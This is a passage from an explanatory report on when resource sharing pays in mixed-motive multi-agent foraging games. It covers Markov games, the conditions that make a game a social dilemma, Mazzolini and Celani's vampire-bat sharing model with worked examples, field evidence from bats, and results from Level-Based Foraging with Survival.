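# Resource sharing in mixed-motive foraging environments, and the parameters that make it pay

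## What a mixed-motive foraging environment is

A mixed-motive foraging environment is a simulated world in which several agents gather food and each agent's choices change what the others can gather. The agents are computer programs, most of which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward (reinforcement learning), though some recent ones are language models that act on written instructions. Researchers use these environments to find out when cooperation benefits the agents, because they can change one setting, such as the amount of food, while keeping the others fixed.

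Many of these environments are maps. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses a game called Gathering, which puts two players on a grid with a patch of apples. An apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a fixed delay. Each player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the map for a while. Firing earns no points, so its only use is to keep the rival away from the apples. After 40 million steps of training, players fired often where apples grew back slowly or where removed rivals stayed away for a long time, and less where apples were plentiful. In other environments, agents move one after another. *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) has four such agents, which carry fruit and greens and can put down half a unit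 of food for another agent to pick up.

The term "mixed-motive" comes from Thomas Schelling, who used it to describe a player and "the ambivalence of his relation to the other player" (quoted in McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020, *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*). Players' interests are completely opposed in Go and coincide in the card game Hanabi. Foragers on a shared map fall between these two cases because they all do better if food keeps growing, but each benefits from taking the next apple for itself.

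### Markov games

Most of this work rests on the Markov game, a game that unfolds over many steps. It has a set of states (where the agents stand, where the food is, who holds what), a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state once the agents have acted, and a reward for each agent at each step. An agent often sees only part of the state, say the cells around it. Its *policy* is the rule that turns what it sees into probabilities over its actions. Its *return* is the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

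$$G_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r_{i,t}\right]$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by $\gamma$, giving a time horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Leibo and colleagues use 0.99, so their horizon is 100 steps, and an apple 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now. Mazzolini and Celani (2019), in *Generosity, selfishness and exploitation as optimal greedy strategies for resource sharing*, interpret $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the game ends after any given round, so the horizon is the expected number of rounds.

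The *collective return*, $U$, is the sum of all agents' returns. It doesn't depend on how those returns are distributed, so ten apples for one agent and none for another count the same as five each.

A set of policies, one per agent, is a *Nash equilibrium* if no agent could raise its own return by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. A game can have several equilibria, and one may be worse than another for every agent.

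Learning agents may never reach a game's equilibrium. The usual baseline is the *independent learner*, an agent that trains on its own reward alone and treats the other agents as part of the environment. It does not reason that if it shares now, the others will learn to share. If its sharing changes how the others behave, it observes only that its environment has changed, and it may not connect the change with its own actions.

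If agents fail to learn to share, that is weak evidence that sharing doesn't benefit them. In the task Malenfant and Richards (2025) study in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, each agent can open its own door for a small reward, and all of them get a larger reward if every door opens, but there is only one key. An agent that has used the key loses nothing by dropping it for another agent. In the basic version of the task, every algorithm they tried, including several designed for teams, reached the joint reward less often than agents moving at random. Plain policy-gradient learners did better than random once their input included their own last action.

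### When a foraging world is a social dilemma

In a textbook game "cooperate" and "defect" are single moves. On a map they are patterns of behaviour over hundreds of steps, so researchers sort whole policies into two groups by something they can measure. Leibo and colleagues used the rate of beam fire. Given a cooperating and a defecting group of policies, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, count a Markov game as a social dilemma when three conditions hold:

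1. The collective return is higher if an agent cooperates than if it defects, whatever the others do.
2. For each agent there is at least one combination of the others' policies against which it earns more by defecting.
3. Every agent earns more when all cooperate than when all defect.

The Prisoner's Dilemma meets all three. In Leibo and colleagues' version, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. The total payoff falls from 6 to 4 when one player defects and to 2 when both do, yet each player gains 1 by switching to defection.

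Condition 2 holds if defecting yields more than cooperating with even one combination of partners. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, distinguish two reasons to defect. *Greed* applies when exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating with it, and *fear* applies when defecting among defectors yields more than being the one cooperator they exploit. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, while the Stag Hunt has only fear. In the Stag Hunt, two cooperators get 4 each and a defector gets 3 from a cooperator, so cooperation is the best reply to cooperation, but a lone cooperator gets 0.

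Here, sharing food is the cooperative policy and keeping it is the defecting one. *Strategic sharing* means giving away part of a resource when, and to the extent that, this raises both the giver's long-run return and the group's. If greed applies, mutual sharing cannot be an equilibrium, because either agent would gain by keeping its food. If only fear applies, mutual sharing can be an equilibrium, and whether sharing is the better policy depends on the partner. If neither applies, sharing is the better policy against any partner and there is no dilemma. Finding the parameters that make sharing worthwhile therefore largely means finding the point at which greed disappears.

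These conditions must hold in the program itself, not only in how it is described. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, ran 540 language-model agents in groups of four on a task that reads like a commons problem: each period, every agent decides how much to draw from a shared stock that regrows. When asked afterwards how much they would withdraw at each level of withdrawal by the others, none of the 540 gave a maximum-extraction schedule. This is not evidence of cooperation because, as the paper points out, the program granted every request in full and the stock level affected nobody's payoff, so no agent could help or harm another. Under those rules, taking less changes the collective return by exactly as much as it changes the agent's own, so conditions 1 and 2 cannot both hold.

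### Transfer, restraint and reward sharing

The word "sharing" is used for several different things, and a result about one of them can't be assumed to hold for the others.

A *resource transfer* is an action inside the environment that moves food or tokens from one agent to another, such as dropping fruit for a neighbour or passing food to a partner. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) includes a PASS action in a very small environment modelled on experiments with capuchin monkeys. One agent controls the food and at each step either eats it or passes it to a partner who has none.

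*Restraint* and *upkeep* benefit other agents through a common resource. Agents show restraint when they leave some apples unpicked so that the patch regrows, as the game Commons Harvest requires. They do upkeep when they clean the river that feeds an orchard, as in the game Clean Up. Hughes and colleagues class games of restraint as commons dilemmas and games of upkeep as public goods dilemmas. Agents don't pass food to each other in either kind of game. The benefit goes to whoever is there to collect it, so an agent that shows restraint or does upkeep cannot choose who gains, unlike an agent that gives food.

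*Reward sharing* leaves the food where it is and changes what the agents train on. In the scheme of Willis and colleagues each of $n$ agents keeps a share $s$ of its own return and divides the rest equally among the others:

$$G_i' = s\,G_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} G_j$$

If two agents earn 10 and 2 and $s$ is 0.75, the learning algorithm credits them with 8 and 4, so the total is still 12. The game's self-interest level, $s^*$, is the largest $s$ at which cooperation is still every agent's best choice. In other schemes, the agents decide on the transfers themselves. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) adds gifting actions that move reward between players, and in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) each agent sets what fraction of its reward every other agent receives. *Resolving social dilemmas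 with minimal reward transfer* (2023) treats all such transfers as zero-sum, so the collective return can rise only if they change how agents behave. Transferring food can raise the collective return even if behavior stays the same, because a meal can be worth more to one agent than to another.

Yoshida and Man's experiment separates food transfer from reward sharing. The food was the same in every condition, and the agent that had it could always pass it to its partner. When that agent's objective covered only its own energy, it rarely did so, and letting it observe the partner's energy made little difference. When the objective also included the partner's need, at half the weight of its own, the agent fed the partner and both stayed alive for long episodes.

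### Two senses of "altruistic"

"Altruistic" can describe what an agent does or what it values. A *fully altruistic policy* gives away the whole resource, regardless of the effect on the giver. An agent with altruistic *preferences* cares only about the rewards of others ($s = 0$ in the formula above). Such an agent may not follow a fully altruistic policy, because it may still eat if a meal today lets it gather more for others tomorrow.

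Neither sense is the same as maximising the sum of all rewards. An agent that maximises the sum ($s = 1/n$) gives its own reward the same weight as anyone else's, so it keeps the food whenever it would benefit most from it. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) makes the same distinction in psychology's terms, using "prosocial" for maximising collective welfare and "altruistic" for maximising other people's benefit.

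Labels in the experimental papers do not always match these definitions. McKee and colleagues describe preferences as angles, with 0° for selfish, 45° for prosocial and 90° for altruistic agents, and train each agent on its own reward minus a penalty for deviating from its angle. An "altruistic" agent therefore still gains from every apple it eats, other things equal. A prosocial agent meets its 45° target when its own reward equals the average of the others' rewards, which can happen even when everyone's reward is low.

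### What "sharing beats both" has to mean

The claim that sharing does better than keeping everything and better than giving everything away is testable only if it fixes whose return counts, and against which partners. Write $\rho$ for the policies of the other agents. Sharing beats both extremes against $\rho$ if

$$G_i(\text{share}, \rho) > G_i(\text{keep}, \rho) \quad\text{and}\quad G_i(\text{share}, \rho) > G_i(\text{give all}, \rho),$$

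and if the same two inequalities hold for the collective return $U$.

Comparing a population of sharers with a population of keepers is too easy a test, because sharers can do better as a group even when no individual has a reason to share. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, mutual cooperation beats mutual defection, but no player has a reason to cooperate. The comparison can also make full altruism look better than it is. Two agents who each pick one apple and give it to the other end up with one apple each, just as if both had kept theirs. An agent that gives everything away ends up worse off only when its partner does not do the same. If the claim is that sharing is stable among sharers, $\rho$ should be a sharing policy, and sharing should be the best reply to it.

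The returns must also be those that the environment itself gives. An agent trained with reward sharing receives credit for food that other agents eat, so its training score can rise while it eats little. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026), a set of twenty mixed-motive environments, guards against this confusion by keeping the game's payoffs and the learner's reward in separate layers of the software.

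### Dividing food once

Suppose an agent holds $R$ units of food and gives a fraction $x$ to a partner, and then the game ends. The giver keeps $(1-x)R$ and the partner gets $xR$. The total is $R$ for every $x$, so sharing cannot raise the collective return, and the giver does best with $x = 0$.

Mazzolini and Celani start from a version with two options, an even split or a selfish split that gives the owner $R(1+\delta)/2$, where $\delta$ sets how unequal the selfish split is. With $R = 8$ units and $\delta = 1/2$, the owner chooses between 4 and 4 or 6 and 2. An owner who splits evenly gives up $c = R\delta/2$, here 2 units, and the partner gains the same amount, $b$. Repeating the division does not help if the owner is always the same and the supply never changes, because the owner still gains the same amount from the selfish split in every round. They also point out that the standard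 evolutionary account of reciprocity cannot work when $b = c$, because it needs the chance of meeting again to exceed $c/b$, which is then 1.

There are two ways out. The food may be worth more to the partner. Garbus and Pollack's agents earn 1 point in a step when they eat fruit and greens together and 0.1 when they eat only one of them, so a piece of fruit does far more for someone who has only greens. Or the gift may have later effects. Let $L_g$ and $L_p$ be the discounted later gains to giver and partner. The gift then changes the two returns that matter by

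$$\Delta G_{\text{giver}} = L_g - c, \qquad \Delta U = (b - c) + L_g + L_p .$$

If the partner values the food more than the giver does, $b$ is larger than $c$ and sharing raises the total, but this alone doesn't benefit the giver. Sharing is strategic only if the giver gets enough back for $L_g$ to exceed $c$, whether through a trade a moment later or a better harvest next week.

For a *partial* gift to be the best choice, the effect of giving also has to level off at some point. If every unit given had the same effect as the last, the best gift would always be nothing or everything. Suppose an agent holds 8 units of food. Anyone who eats at least 2 units today can forage tomorrow and brings home food worth 6 units in today's terms, and the two agents split tomorrow's food evenly.

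| Units given | Giver's return | Partner's return | Collective return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 + 3 = 11 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 14 |
| 2 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 2 + 6 = 8 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 20 |
| 8 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 8 + 3 = 11 | 14 |

A gift of 2 units beats both extremes, for the giver and for the pair. An even split is just as good for the pair but leaves the giver worse off than keeping everything. If the partner kept tomorrow's food for itself, the giver would get nothing back for its 2 units.

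The benefit in the table comes from having a partner that has eaten and is therefore fit to forage. Mazzolini and Celani took this mechanism from vampire bats.

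## Sharing that keeps a partner able to forage

Vampire bats live on blood alone. Wilkinson (1990) reported in *Food Sharing in Vampire Bats* that a bat starves after two nights without a meal unless a roostmate feeds it. A starved bat brings nothing back to the roost, so a bat that expects to eat from a roostmate's catch on some later night has a selfish reason to keep that roostmate alive. Mazzolini and Celani built this reason into a two-player game that they could solve exactly. Each player wants only to get as much food for itself as it can over the time it expects to play.

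### The rules of the game

Each round has four steps.

1. Chance picks one player to gather. Player 1 gathers with probability $q = (1+m)/2$ and player 2 gathers otherwise. The number $m$, between −1 and 1, measures how unequal the roles are (Mazzolini and Celani write it $s$). At $m = 0$ each player is equally likely to gather, and at $m = 1$ player 1 always does.
2. The gatherer brings back $R = a \cdot h$ units of food. Here $a$ is the abundance of food in the environment and $h$ is the gatherer's health, which is 1 or 0. An exhausted gatherer, with $h = 0$, brings back nothing.
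3. The gatherer splits the food evenly or selfishly. As before, a selfish split gives it $R(1+\delta)/2$ and its partner the rest. The inequity strength $\delta$ goes up to 1, where a selfish gatherer keeps everything.
4. Both players eat. A player that gets at least $\theta$ units is healthy in the next round, and a player that gets less is exhausted.

A player's policy is the probability that it splits evenly when it has food to divide. Each player maximises its own discounted return, with discount factor $\gamma$.

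When $a = 1$ and $\theta = 1/2$, an even split gives each player exactly what it needs. A selfish split leaves the partner exhausted. The next gatherer is chosen at random. If it is the same player as before, it harvests as usual. If it is the exhausted partner, the harvest is zero and both players go hungry. Both are then exhausted, so neither can gather again, and every later round is worth 0 to both. An exhausted partner recovers only if a healthy gatherer feeds it half the food before its turn comes.

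### When an even split pays

Suppose player 1 has just gathered one unit. Splitting it evenly costs player 1 $\delta/2$ now. If player 1 also gathers next, the split makes no difference to what it can harvest, because player 1 is healthy either way. If player 2 gathers next, which happens with probability $1-q$, a healthy partner is worth some amount $V$ to player 1 and an exhausted one is worth nothing. So player 1 should split evenly if

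$$\gamma\,(1-q)\,V > \frac{\delta}{2}.$$

The value of $V$ depends on how player 2 divides its own food. If both players always split evenly, each gets 1/2 in every round, so $V = \frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)}$. Putting this into the inequality gives $\gamma > \delta/(\delta + 1 - q)$. Player 2's condition is the same with $q$ in place of $1-q$. The player that gathers more often has the harder condition to meet, since it depends less on the other, and both players share if

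$$\gamma > \frac{2\delta}{1-|m|+2\delta}.$$

Rearranged as a time horizon, the condition is $\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > 1 + \frac{2\delta}{1-|m|}$. With equal roles and a selfish share of three quarters ($\delta = 1/2$), players need to expect more than 2 rounds. If a selfish player can take everything, players need to expect more than 3. These horizons are short because the penalty for starving a partner is so severe.

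If player 2 is selfish, a healthy player 2 is worth less to player 1. It hands over only $(1-\delta)/2$, which leaves player 1 exhausted, and player 1 then gets food only for as long as player 2 keeps gathering. This gives $V = \frac{1-\delta}{2(1-\gamma(1-q))}$, and selfishness is each player's best reply to the other's selfishness when

$$\gamma < \frac{2\delta}{1+|m|}.$$

With equal roles and $\delta = 1/2$, mutual sharing is an equilibrium at every $\gamma$ above 1/2 and mutual selfishness at every $\gamma$ below 1, so both are equilibria when $\gamma$ is between 1/2 and 1. Mazzolini and Celani call sharing the optimal strategy throughout that range because both players earn more when they both share, whoever gathers first. This is a fair way to rank the two equilibria, but we can't infer from it which one a pair of learners would reach.

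For equal roles, the same conditions show how the type of game changes as players become more patient. Below $\gamma = 2\delta/(1+2\delta)$, a selfish player gains by exploiting a sharer (greed), as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. From there up to $\gamma = 2\delta$, that gain is gone, but a player still does worse by sharing with a selfish partner than by being selfish too (fear), as in the Stag Hunt. Above $2\delta$, an even split is the better choice against either kind of partner, so there is no dilemma. Because $\gamma$ is always below 1, players can reach this last range only if $\delta$ is below 1/2, meaning that even a selfish gatherer leaves its partner more than a quarter of the food.

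The remaining possibility is that one player shares and the other does not. If player 1 gathers more often, this is the equilibrium when

$$\frac{2\delta}{1+m} < \gamma < \frac{2\delta}{1-m+2\delta}.$$

Above the lower limit, player 2 does better by keeping player 1 healthy, but anywhere below the upper limit, player 1 does better by letting player 2 go hungry. Mazzolini and Celani call the behavior between the limits exploitation, and it is possible only if $m$ is larger than $\delta$. It cannot happen at $\delta = 1$, because a partner that never gets food from player 1 has no reason to feed it. When $\gamma$ is too low for either sharing or exploitation, both players are selfish.

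### A worked case

With $a = 1$, $\theta = 1/2$, $\delta = 1/2$, $m = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the players expect ten rounds and a selfish gatherer keeps 0.75. The formulas for mutual sharing and mutual selfishness come from Mazzolini and Celani. This report calculated the numbers and added a policy that their game leaves out, in which the gatherer gives all its food away.

*Both split evenly.* Each gets 0.5 in every round, so each return is $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5.0$.

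When both players are selfish, the first gatherer gets 0.75 now. With probability 1/2 it gathers again and faces the same situation, and otherwise the food ends. Its return $G$ therefore satisfies $G = 0.75 + 0.9 \times 0.5 \times G$, so $G = 0.75/0.55 = 1.36$. The partner gets 0.25 each time the first player gathers, for a return of $0.25/0.55 = 0.45$. Averaged over who gathers first, a player earns 0.91.

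*Both give everything away.* The gatherer gets nothing and is exhausted, while its partner eats the whole unit and is healthy. The game continues only if the partner is randomly picked next. If $A$ is the first gatherer's return and $B$ is its partner's, then $A = 0.45B$ and $B = 1 + 0.45A$, so $B = 1.25$ and $A = 0.56$. The average is again 0.91.

The two averages match because each policy leaves exactly one healthy player after every round, whether the gatherer starves itself or its partner. In both cases there is an even chance that the exhausted player gathers next and the food ends. The pair expects to harvest $1/0.55 = 1.82$ units in total, however it divides them.

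A sharing population beats both alternatives, but a harder test is to change one player's policy while its partner keeps splitting evenly. A selfish player still earns 1.36 if it gathers first. If its partner gathers first, the selfish player's return $X$ satisfies $X = 0.5 + 0.45 \times 1.36 + 0.45X$, so $X = 2.02$, and the average of the two cases is 1.69. A player that gives everything away earns 0.65 if it gathers first and 1.44 if its partner does.

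| Policy | Average return if both use it | Average return against an even splitter | Pair's total in that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split evenly | 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| Keep three quarters | 0.91 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| Give everything away | 0.91 | 1.04 | 3.53 |

Sharing gives both the player and the group a higher return. This is also true if a selfish gatherer can take the whole unit, since keeping everything against an even splitter earns 2.11.

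This case is a Stag Hunt, though. Against a selfish partner, an even splitter averages 0.87 and a selfish player 0.91. The difference is tiny, but it favors selfishness, so an independent learner that starts with a selfish partner has no incentive to begin sharing.

### Unequal roles

If $m$ rises to 0.9 and everything else stays the same, Player 1 gathers in 95% of rounds. The limits for exploitation become 0.53 and 0.91, and $\gamma = 0.9$ falls just inside the upper limit.

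Player 1 again gives up 0.25 by splitting evenly. But player 2 gathers next only one time in twenty, so even if player 2 always shares, keeping it healthy is worth only $0.9 \times 0.05 \times 5 = 0.225$ to player 1. Player 1 therefore keeps three quarters. Player 2 lives on the quarter that player 1 leaves. Its return from a round in which a healthy player 1 gathers is 1.72, so keeping player 1 healthy is worth $0.9 \times 0.95 \times 1.72 = 1.47$ to it. Player 2 therefore splits evenly when it has food to divide, even though player 1 never does.

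Mutual sharing would have given each player 5.0. Instead, Player 1, the exploiter, ends up with 5.17, a gain of 0.17, and Player 2 ends up with 1.74, a loss of 3.26. The pair's total falls from 10 to 6.9. Mazzolini and Celani describe exploitation as "for the satisfaction of both players", which is true only in the sense that neither could do better by changing its own policy.

If the horizon is long, mutual sharing breaks down only when the players are very unequal. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it survives until one player gathers about 94% of the time. At $\gamma = 0.75$, a horizon of four rounds, it fails at 83%, and at $\gamma = 0.6$ it fails at 67%. Mazzolini and Celani also interpret $m$ as a difference in how often the two players succeed at gathering, in which case the more skilled forager stops sharing.

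### Too little food and too much

Everything so far assumed that an even split feeds the partner and a selfish split does not. For other values of $a$ and $\theta$, this holds only if

$$1-\delta < \frac{2\theta}{a} \le 1.$$

Outside this window, a selfish split is the best choice whatever the horizon. With $\theta = 1/2$ and $\delta = 1/2$, the window is $1 \le a < 2$.

Suppose food is scarce, with $a = 0.8$. An even split gives each player 0.4, which is too little for either, so both are exhausted and foraging stops at once. A selfish split gives 0.6 and 0.2, and at least one player can go on foraging. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and equal roles, selfishness is better for the pair as well as for the gatherer. Two selfish players harvest 1.45 units in total, compared with 0.8 for two even splitters.

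If food is plentiful, with $a = 2$, a selfish gatherer keeps 1.5 and leaves 0.5, which is all its partner needs. Both players stay healthy and the pair harvests 2 units per round under either split. A more generous gift would only move food from one player to the other, as when players divide food just once.

The upper end of the window, $2\theta/(1-\delta)$, rises with how much food a selfish player can keep. At $\delta = 0.1$ sharing stops at $a = 1.11$, because the partner does nearly as well from a selfish split as from an even one. At $\delta = 1$ there is no upper end, because a partner that gets nothing starves however rich the environment is. So when foragers cannot defend their food, a player gives up little by splitting evenly, but even splits are also unnecessary over a wider range of abundance. Inside the window, the amount of food doesn't affect the players' choices, because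 it multiplies every return by the same factor.

This matters when designing an environment, because adding food can make cooperation more or less likely. Scarcity brought more aggression in the Gathering game of Leibo and colleagues, but in the sharing game cooperation disappears both when food is very scarce and when it is very plentiful. The field observations that Mazzolini and Celani cite bear mainly on scarcity. Chimpanzees in the Taï National Park share more after killing an adult colobus monkey than after catching an infant, and rainforest chimpanzees seem to share more than those of the savanna woodland. For abundance, Mazzolini and Celani draw a comparison with human societies, in which Bushmen groups living close to subsistence insist on sharing and groups that can accumulate resources are more unequal. They present this as speculation that would need further modelling.

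### Random health and other limits

The result depends on food determining who can forage. To test this, Mazzolini and Celani assigned a player's health at random with probability $\eta$, regardless of what the player had eaten, and solved the game numerically for four combinations of $m$ and $\delta$. As $\eta$ rose, the players needed a longer horizon to share, and eventually no horizon was long enough. The probability that a random assignment made a player healthy made no difference.

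The rules lead to a simple formula for this, which is own arithmetic and not in the paper. A gift affects the partner's health only with probability $1-\eta$, and the same is true of every later gift that depends on it, so randomness works exactly like impatience:

$$\gamma\,(1-\eta) > \frac{2\delta}{1-|m|+2\delta}.$$

In the worked case the right-hand side is 0.5, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ sharing remains an equilibrium until health depends on chance about 44% of the time. This fairly robust result matters because collapse is rarely as final as in the basic game, and feeding a partner is less urgent when it sometimes recovers by itself.

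Mazzolini and Celani also let the partner refuse an unequal offer, in which case neither player eats. This changes nothing, because refusing leaves both players exhausted and the partner always does better to accept.

Relaxing two other simplifications would matter more: health has only two levels, and the gatherer has only two ways to divide the food. With $a = 1$ and $\theta = 1/2$, an even split is the smallest gift that keeps the partner healthy. With $a = 1.5$, an even split gives the partner 0.75 when 0.5 would be enough, so a gatherer free to choose any amount would give only a third of its food. The argument therefore supports giving a partner enough food to stay able to forage, and supports an equal split only when the partner needs half.

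The game also has only two players, so it doesn't predict who would feed a hungry player if two healthy players could each leave it to the other. A healthy gatherer always succeeds, so the model leaves out the benefit of pooling food against bad luck, even though bad luck is why real bats go hungry.

Finally, the players have no memory of who shared before, though each can tell whether its partner is healthy. This differs from the usual account of reciprocity, in which players help those who have helped them and withhold help from those who have not. In this game, a selfish player loses only because its partner can no longer gather, not because anyone punishes it.

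### What vampire bats do

Mazzolini and Celani cite a chance of about 18% that a bat fails to feed on a given night, so bats regularly come home hungry to roostmates that have eaten. Most of the food passes from mothers to their own young, who received 77 of the 110 donations recorded in the original field study. Relatedness explains those donations without any game theory, so the evidence that bears on the model concerns adults, especially unrelated ones.

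Wilkinson (1984), in *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat*, found that sharing in the wild depended equally and independently on relatedness and on the other bat's opportunity to repay. He also assembled a captive group of unrelated bats. *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats* (2015) recounts that he fasted one bat per night, and that bats returned earlier donations more often than chance would predict. But bats had only six opportunities to repay a donor, and did so on four of them. Such a small sample left room for simpler explanations, and other biologists looked for them. Bats might mistake strangers for kin, feed everyone in the group alike, or give food to stop a hungry roostmate from harassing them.

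In *Food sharing in vampire bats*, Carter and Wilkinson tested these explanations on a larger scale. Over two years they fasted 20 bats individually, in a colony where some bats were related and all were equally familiar with one another. The help a bat had received from another predicted its donations to that bat better than relatedness or harassment did. *Reciprocity*, a review of the subject across species, treats the early findings as replicated. It also describes the method that later experiments share, in which researchers remove a bat from the colony, keep it hungry for a day, return it and record which bats feed it.

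Bats in dire need are the most likely to receive blood, according to *Principles of cooperation across systems*, which supports the idea that food goes where it prevents starvation. The model also requires a donor to recognise a hungry partner, which is plausible for bats but less well established. *The smell of hunger* reports that Norway rats adjust their help to a partner's need, apparently by smell, and suggests that bats might do something similar because they groom and sniff each other before sharing.

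The assumption of equal roles and a long horizon also looks reasonable for some bats. *Social dominance and cooperation in female vampire bats* found little sign of a strict hierarchy among females and suggests that each may benefit when others in her group survive. It adds that cause and effect are hard to separate, since sharing might reduce competition over food or might have evolved because competition was already low. *Social foraging in vampire bats is predicted by long-term cooperative relationships* (Ripperger and Carter, 2021) reports that females often feed bonded partners that failed to find blood, including unrelated ones, and that these bonds form through roosting together and grooming.

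The assumption of no memory fits the bats less well. If past help predicts present help, the obvious explanation is that bats keep track of it, but the same correlation could appear without memory. If only some pairs of bats gain from keeping each other fed, those pairs will share in both directions and the rest won't share at all, so help given would correlate with help received across many pairs. *Game theory in biology*, a review of fifty years of work, cites a conclusion that firm evidence of strict reciprocity in animal societies is rare. It also notes growing interest in alternatives such as pseudo-reciprocity, in which an animal helps another because the other's self-interested behaviour then benefits the helper. Mazzolini and Celani's game comes close to pseudo-reciprocity.

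They propose two experiments on bats. One would confine a bat to the roost so that it can never forage, and test whether its partner gives it less. The other would vary the food supply to test whether scarcity or a glut reduces sharing. The confinement experiment would not distinguish their explanation from ordinary reciprocity, because a bat that can't hunt can't repay a gift, so a strict reciprocator would stop feeding it too. Distinguishing the two would require a bat that can still hunt but has a record of not sharing.

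### Level-Based Foraging with Survival

The equilibria of the two-player game follow from algebra, so the players don't have to learn anything. *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzi, Alippi and Cini, 2025) describes a larger environment in which ten agents learn by trial and error whether to eat food or use it to keep everyone foraging.

In Level-Based Foraging, agents move around a grid collecting scattered food. Every agent and every item has a level, and a group can collect an item only if its members' levels add up to at least the item's level. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven versions of this environment, with two to four agents on grids from 8×8 to 15×15. All agents received the same reward, so the comparison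 tested coordination, and no agent had a motive to keep food from another. A simple actor-critic method in which each agent learns independently scored at least 0.89 on all seven tasks, where the best score by any algorithm was 1.00. Independent Q-learning did well on small grids but scored only 0.17 to 0.54 on the three largest. Agents that learn independently can therefore do well in this kind of environment, but their performance depends heavily on the algorithm.

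In the survival version, each agent has its own reward, but all agents share a clock. The clock starts at 100 steps and loses one per step, and the episode ends when it reaches zero or after 500 steps, whichever comes first. An agent that finds food can eat it for an immediate reward or carry it to a landmark in the middle of the map. Delivering food there earns no reward but adds ten steps to the clock for each unit of the food's value. An agent can carry only one item at a time and can still eat it on the way. Reaching the full 500 steps takes deliveries worth at least 40 units, or four units per agent if they divide the work evenly.

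Delivery gives all ten agents extra time, including any that only ever eat, so the agent that delivers benefits too. Missing a meal does not make an agent worse at foraging. But as in the two-player game, foraging stops early for everyone if everyone consumes everything at once.

There are three difficulty settings. Easy is a 9×9 grid with four level 1 items and four level 2 items, Medium is 12×12 with five of each, and Hard is 15×15 with six of each. A level 2 item takes at least two agents to lift. Hard has the most food but only about half as much per cell as Easy, and its larger grid also means longer trips to the landmark. Comparing the settings therefore can't show whether scarcer food or longer trips cause the harm.

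On Easy, all the main methods reached high returns, including independent learners. On Hard, every method except Marzi and colleagues' own learned to eat but not to deliver. Their method adds a manager, a learned policy that sends each agent a goal every five steps. The agents train on the manager's advantage rather than on the food they eat. This advantage is how much better things went for an agent after a goal than the manager had predicted. Marzi and colleagues compared this method with two variants that put the agent's own food back into its training signal. The table gives average returns over eight runs, with standard deviations.

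| What each agent trains on | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's advantage | 1467 ± 183 | 1221 ± 138 | 1168 ± 155 |
| Manager's advantage plus own food | 1682 ± 290 | 768 ± 435 | 381 ± 12 |
| Own food only | 565 ± 217 | 446 ± 9 | 375 ± 14 |

On Hard, agents trained on the manager's advantage earned about three times as much as agents trained on their own food. Training on the manager's advantage isn't reward sharing, because in this set-up the manager's estimate for each agent depends on that agent's own rewards.

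The time horizon may be part of the explanation. All the methods use a discount factor of 0.99, which gives an ordinary agent a horizon of about 100 steps. An episode lasts that long if nobody delivers anything, so at the start of an episode the extra time from a delivery lies at the edge of what the agent can take into account. The manager applies the same discount factor once per goal, so with five steps per goal its horizon is 500 steps, the longest an episode can last. Marzi and colleagues themselves credit the way their method assigns rewards, and they report that results were on average robust to the interval between goals. But they found that a shorter interval of two steps, which also shortens the manager's horizon, could hurt performance in the scenario that needs longer planning. A short horizon can't be the full explanation, however, since agents with a horizon of 100 steps did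 learn to cooperate on Easy.

A more serious limit on what these results show about incentives is that all ten agents share one policy. When training makes delivery more likely, it does so for all of them, so no agent can learn to eat everything it finds while living off the others' deliveries. The returns on Hard show that a group of deliverers earns far more than a group of eaters, but not whether a single eater among nine deliverers would earn even more. It could well do so, since it would benefit from the longer episode without giving up a meal.

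## Pooling food against bad luck

In Mazzolini and Celani's game, a healthy gatherer always brings food home. Real foragers sometimes fail through bad luck, and that alone can give them a reason to share if each forager's stock grows in proportion to its size, as a herd or a store of seed does.

### Why fluctuations slow growth

A herd that grows by 50% one year and shrinks by 50% the next ends up at 75% of its original size, although its average yearly change was zero. *Cooperation Evolution in Random Multiplicative Environments* (Yaari and Solomon, 2018) gives a more extreme example, in which an agent's stock either doubles or falls to a third each period, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 7/6, so the expected stock grows by a sixth every period. But over a long run an agent has about as many bad periods as good ones, and each pair of one good and one bad multiplies its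 stock by 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, so almost every agent on its own is ruined. The expected value keeps rising only because a tiny and shrinking fraction of agents build up enormous stocks.

Suppose agents combine their stocks after each period and divide the total evenly. An agent on its own loses about 18% per period in the long run. Two sharers still lose about 2%, but three gain about 4%, so three is the smallest group that survives.

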